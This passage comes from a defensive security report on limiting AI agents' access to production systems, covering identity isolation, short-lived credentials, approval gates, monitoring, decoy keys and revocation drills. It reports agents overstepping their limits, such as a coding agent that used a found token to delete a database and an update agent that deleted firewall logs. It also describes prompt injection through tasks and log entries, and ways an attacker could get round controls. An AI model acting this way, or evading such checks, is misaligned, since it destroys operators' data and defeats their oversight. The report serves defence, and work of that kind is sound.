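Anthropic makes a related distinction between controls that block an attacker and controls that only make an attack tedious, such as extra network hops, rate limits and unusual port numbers. It expects the second kind to lose much of their value against AI, which can work through tedious steps without giving up. AISI's results on Zero Energy, published months later, fit that expectation.

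In April 2026, Anthropic advised isolating services by identity, so that a compromised build server can't query production databases and a compromised laptop can't reach the build server. It recommends giving every program its own cryptographic identity and having each service accept connections only from the callers named in its policy.

At the software company, the billing database would accept connections only from the billing service. If the support agent read the billing service's password and tried to use it, the database would refuse the connection, because the agent couldn't prove it was the billing service. This protection fails if the agent can also read the private key used for that proof. Anthropic recommends tying credentials to hardware, which makes such a key much harder to copy.

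Isolation would not protect against the coding agent, because the deployer is supposed to install the code that the agent merges. Isolation is also slow to build, and Anthropic calls the full approach, zero trust, a multi-year programme. As an early step, Anthropic suggests moving the most widely shared credential into a managed secret store and replacing it.

### Short-lived access

The remaining writers need their access, but perhaps not all the time. A script that runs for ten minutes a night needs write access for 0.7% of the day. If the company grants access only for that period, someone who steals the script's certificate at noon can't use it to change anything.

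This works only if the system that grants access checks that a task is due. If a certificate is enough to get access at any hour, a thief who has the certificate can get access too. The granting system can give out write access to production, so it needs its own entry near the top of the list.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and a fresh check of the agent's identity before every privileged request. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidance covers how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. Revocation matters even for short-lived tokens, because an attacker can do a lot of damage in an hour.

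Short-lived access does little against prompt injection, because the attacker's message arrives as part of the agent's task.

### Approval for changes that can't be undone

Human approval comes last because it relies on somebody paying attention every time. It is most useful for the few actions that the company can't remove from an agent's job and couldn't reverse.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For high-stakes actions, it suggests requiring agreement from several agents as well as a person. The same trick may work on all agents built on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

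Human approval stops being a useful check when reviewers get too many requests. If agents make 300 changes a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer has ten hours of work. If six of them are irreversible, reviewing only those takes 12 minutes. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on a NIST post from August, calls a system that asks about every action a "pop-up farm" and recommends keeping human approval for rare, high-impact steps.

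A company can often make a change reversible instead. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, which gives the customer time to notice a mistake even if nobody read the original request carefully. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, or an attacker will have it do that before deleting the volume.

### Watching the access that remains

After these reductions, the software company still has a billing service and a deployer that can change production. It can't remove their access without stopping the business, so it has to watch how they use that access.

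One useful alert goes off when an identity writes to a resource for the first time. To detect this, the monitoring system records every pair of identity and resource it has seen. If 200 writers each start using two new resources a year, that makes about eight alerts a week, which a small team can investigate. Midnight Blizzard's new applications would probably have triggered an alert when they first accessed mailboxes, provided the system treated those mailboxes as sensitive and monitored reads as well as writes.

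This alert misses an identity that damages something it changes every day, so the team can also set limits on volume. If the retailer's support agent usually corrects 40 addresses a day, an alert at 200 would catch an attempt to rewrite the whole database, but not a single fraudulent change. Where the action is hard to undo, the system should pause the identity as well as send an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and keeping agents in areas where they can't write to the logs.

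A decoy credential looks like a real key, but no legitimate program uses it, and it should give access to nothing. The team leaves it where an intruder would search, such as a configuration file or a secret store, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Decoys can also catch agents that stray from their task. If PocketOS's coding agent had tried a decoy before the real token, the alarm would have warned the company before the deletion.

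A decoy key sets off the alarm only if the intruder tries it. If a folder contains four real keys and one decoy, an intruder who tries one at random will set off the alarm one time in five. The team should keep its record of decoys separate from the writer list, so that somebody who steals the list doesn't learn which keys to avoid.

Anthropic recommends having a model investigate every alert before a person sees it, and giving the model a small set of tools and read-only access to the logs. These limits are sensible because an attacker can plant instructions for the model in a log entry.

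### Revocation drills

Each entry on the list contains instructions for cutting off the identity, and a drill tests whether they work:

1. Tell a responder that an attacker controls a particular identity, and start a clock.
2. Have the responder find the entry, get permission to act, disable the identity and replace any credentials it could have revealed.
3. Meanwhile, have a colleague keep trying to change a harmless test record with the identity's old token. Stop the clock when that no longer works.
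4. Record what else stopped working, and compare it with the entry.

Suppose the responder takes 6 minutes to find the entry, waits 25 minutes for someone with the authority to approve disabling the identity, and disables it in 2. The existing token keeps working for another 45 minutes until it expires, so removing access takes 78 minutes in total. Agreeing in advance who can authorise the action and using shorter-lived tokens could save most of the 70 minutes spent waiting for approval and expiry, while practice with the admin console would save almost no time.

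Anthropic recommends deciding beforehand who can authorise emergency steps, such as replacing a credential, and how fast. It also suggests rehearsing five incidents in the same week, since most exercises assume only one. It would let models collect evidence and take notes during an incident but leave containment decisions to people.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. One practice is to shut down undesired activity, and another is to verify containment before restarting an agent. A drill should include the containment check, because an attacker may have added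 a credential that survives the shutdown. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued guidance in early December calling for faster containment of intrusions that use AI agents.

The team should rehearse on a test copy first, and leave the billing service until it has practised on something less important. Even a well-drilled team won't stop the fastest attacks. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes. A quick response limits what an attacker does next, so the company has to prevent fast, irreversible damage by removing access or delaying deletions.

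### How much evidence supports these steps

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends most of these steps but doesn't measure how much any of them reduces compromises. Anthropic says it ordered its advice by which controls it had seen keep working and which had weakened, but it gives no figures either. The argument for removing access is mainly logical, since an attacker can't use a permission that the identity doesn't have. The benefit of approval or monitoring is harder to estimate because both depend on how people behave when they are busy.

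The agencies also warn that small differences in wording can change the results of existing tests of agents, and that these tests only partly reflect real conditions. They say this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

A company can measure some of the effect itself by counting its writers before and after each change, and by having testers start with control of the support agent and try to reach the billing database. AISI's successful runs had median costs of a few hundred dollars, so tests like this may no longer need a large budget. A few failed attacks don't prove much, though. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

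### Whether agents should work in production

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

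Their reasons include gaps in security tools for agents and the immaturity of the relevant standards. Agents can also behave in ways nobody anticipated and act faster than people can monitor them. When several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also point out that a company may be able to simplify or drop a repetitive task without using an agent.

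In their Cloud Security Alliance briefing, Evron and colleagues start from the danger of moving too slowly. They want companies to be "Mythos-ready", meaning prepared for attackers with AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They urge security teams to adopt agents widely, because people working by hand will struggle to keep up with such attackers. They also want companies to set limits on agents before the agents work near production.

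Anthropic takes a similar view. In April 2026 it predicted that within 24 months, AI models would find vast numbers of old, unnoticed bugs and combine them into working attacks. It advises companies to plan for about ten times as many vulnerability findings and to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Anthropic sells models that do this kind of work, so it gains from their wide adoption, but the later AISI tests support its concern about attackers.

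Anthropic and the six agencies both want limits in place before an agent can do harm. The agencies also give advice on approving agents' high-stakes actions, which implies that they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. The two differ most clearly on whether to accept the delay that manual approval causes. Anthropic recommends automating patch installation wherever a company can accept the risk of an outage, because attackers can use the time that approval takes. The agencies' example of the update agent that deleted firewall logs shows the risk of skipping approval.

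When to give an automated system access probably depends on whether waiting helps an attacker. A flaw in a public website gets more dangerous the longer it goes unpatched, so there is a good case for an automated system that can only install a supplier's patches, particularly if staff can reverse them. Attackers gain nothing if the retailer takes another six months to automate address changes, so it can wait until it has separated read access from write access.

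The agencies' test also needs a writer list to work properly. The software company's support agent would pass if managers judged it by its job, because answering questions about invoices sounds low-risk. It fails once they know it can read the billing service's credential, and passes again after the company closes that path. The coding agent is a harder case. If it keeps writing code for the live website, even with an engineer's approval, the company has chosen the briefing's approach over the agencies' and should guard the agent accordingly.

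### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

Official standards may eventually settle some of this. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols that let agents work together, and funds or conducts research, including on how agents prove their identity.

The work closest to a writer list started with NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, NIST asks how companies might identify agents in their systems and what information about each agent is essential. NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April.

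NIST followed in August with a post on why agents need a strong identity foundation, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). Drawing on comments on the concept paper, NIST says many of the problems are ones identity systems have had for decades, and recommends building on existing standards. That supports extending a company's current identity programme to agents before buying something new. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

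A concept paper and blog posts aren't standards that an auditor could check a company against. The initiative's home, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also changed its name during the year and now appears in official documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, NSA and CISA write "SI agents" for what most companies call AI agents, so it helps to search for both terms when looking for new NIST guidance.
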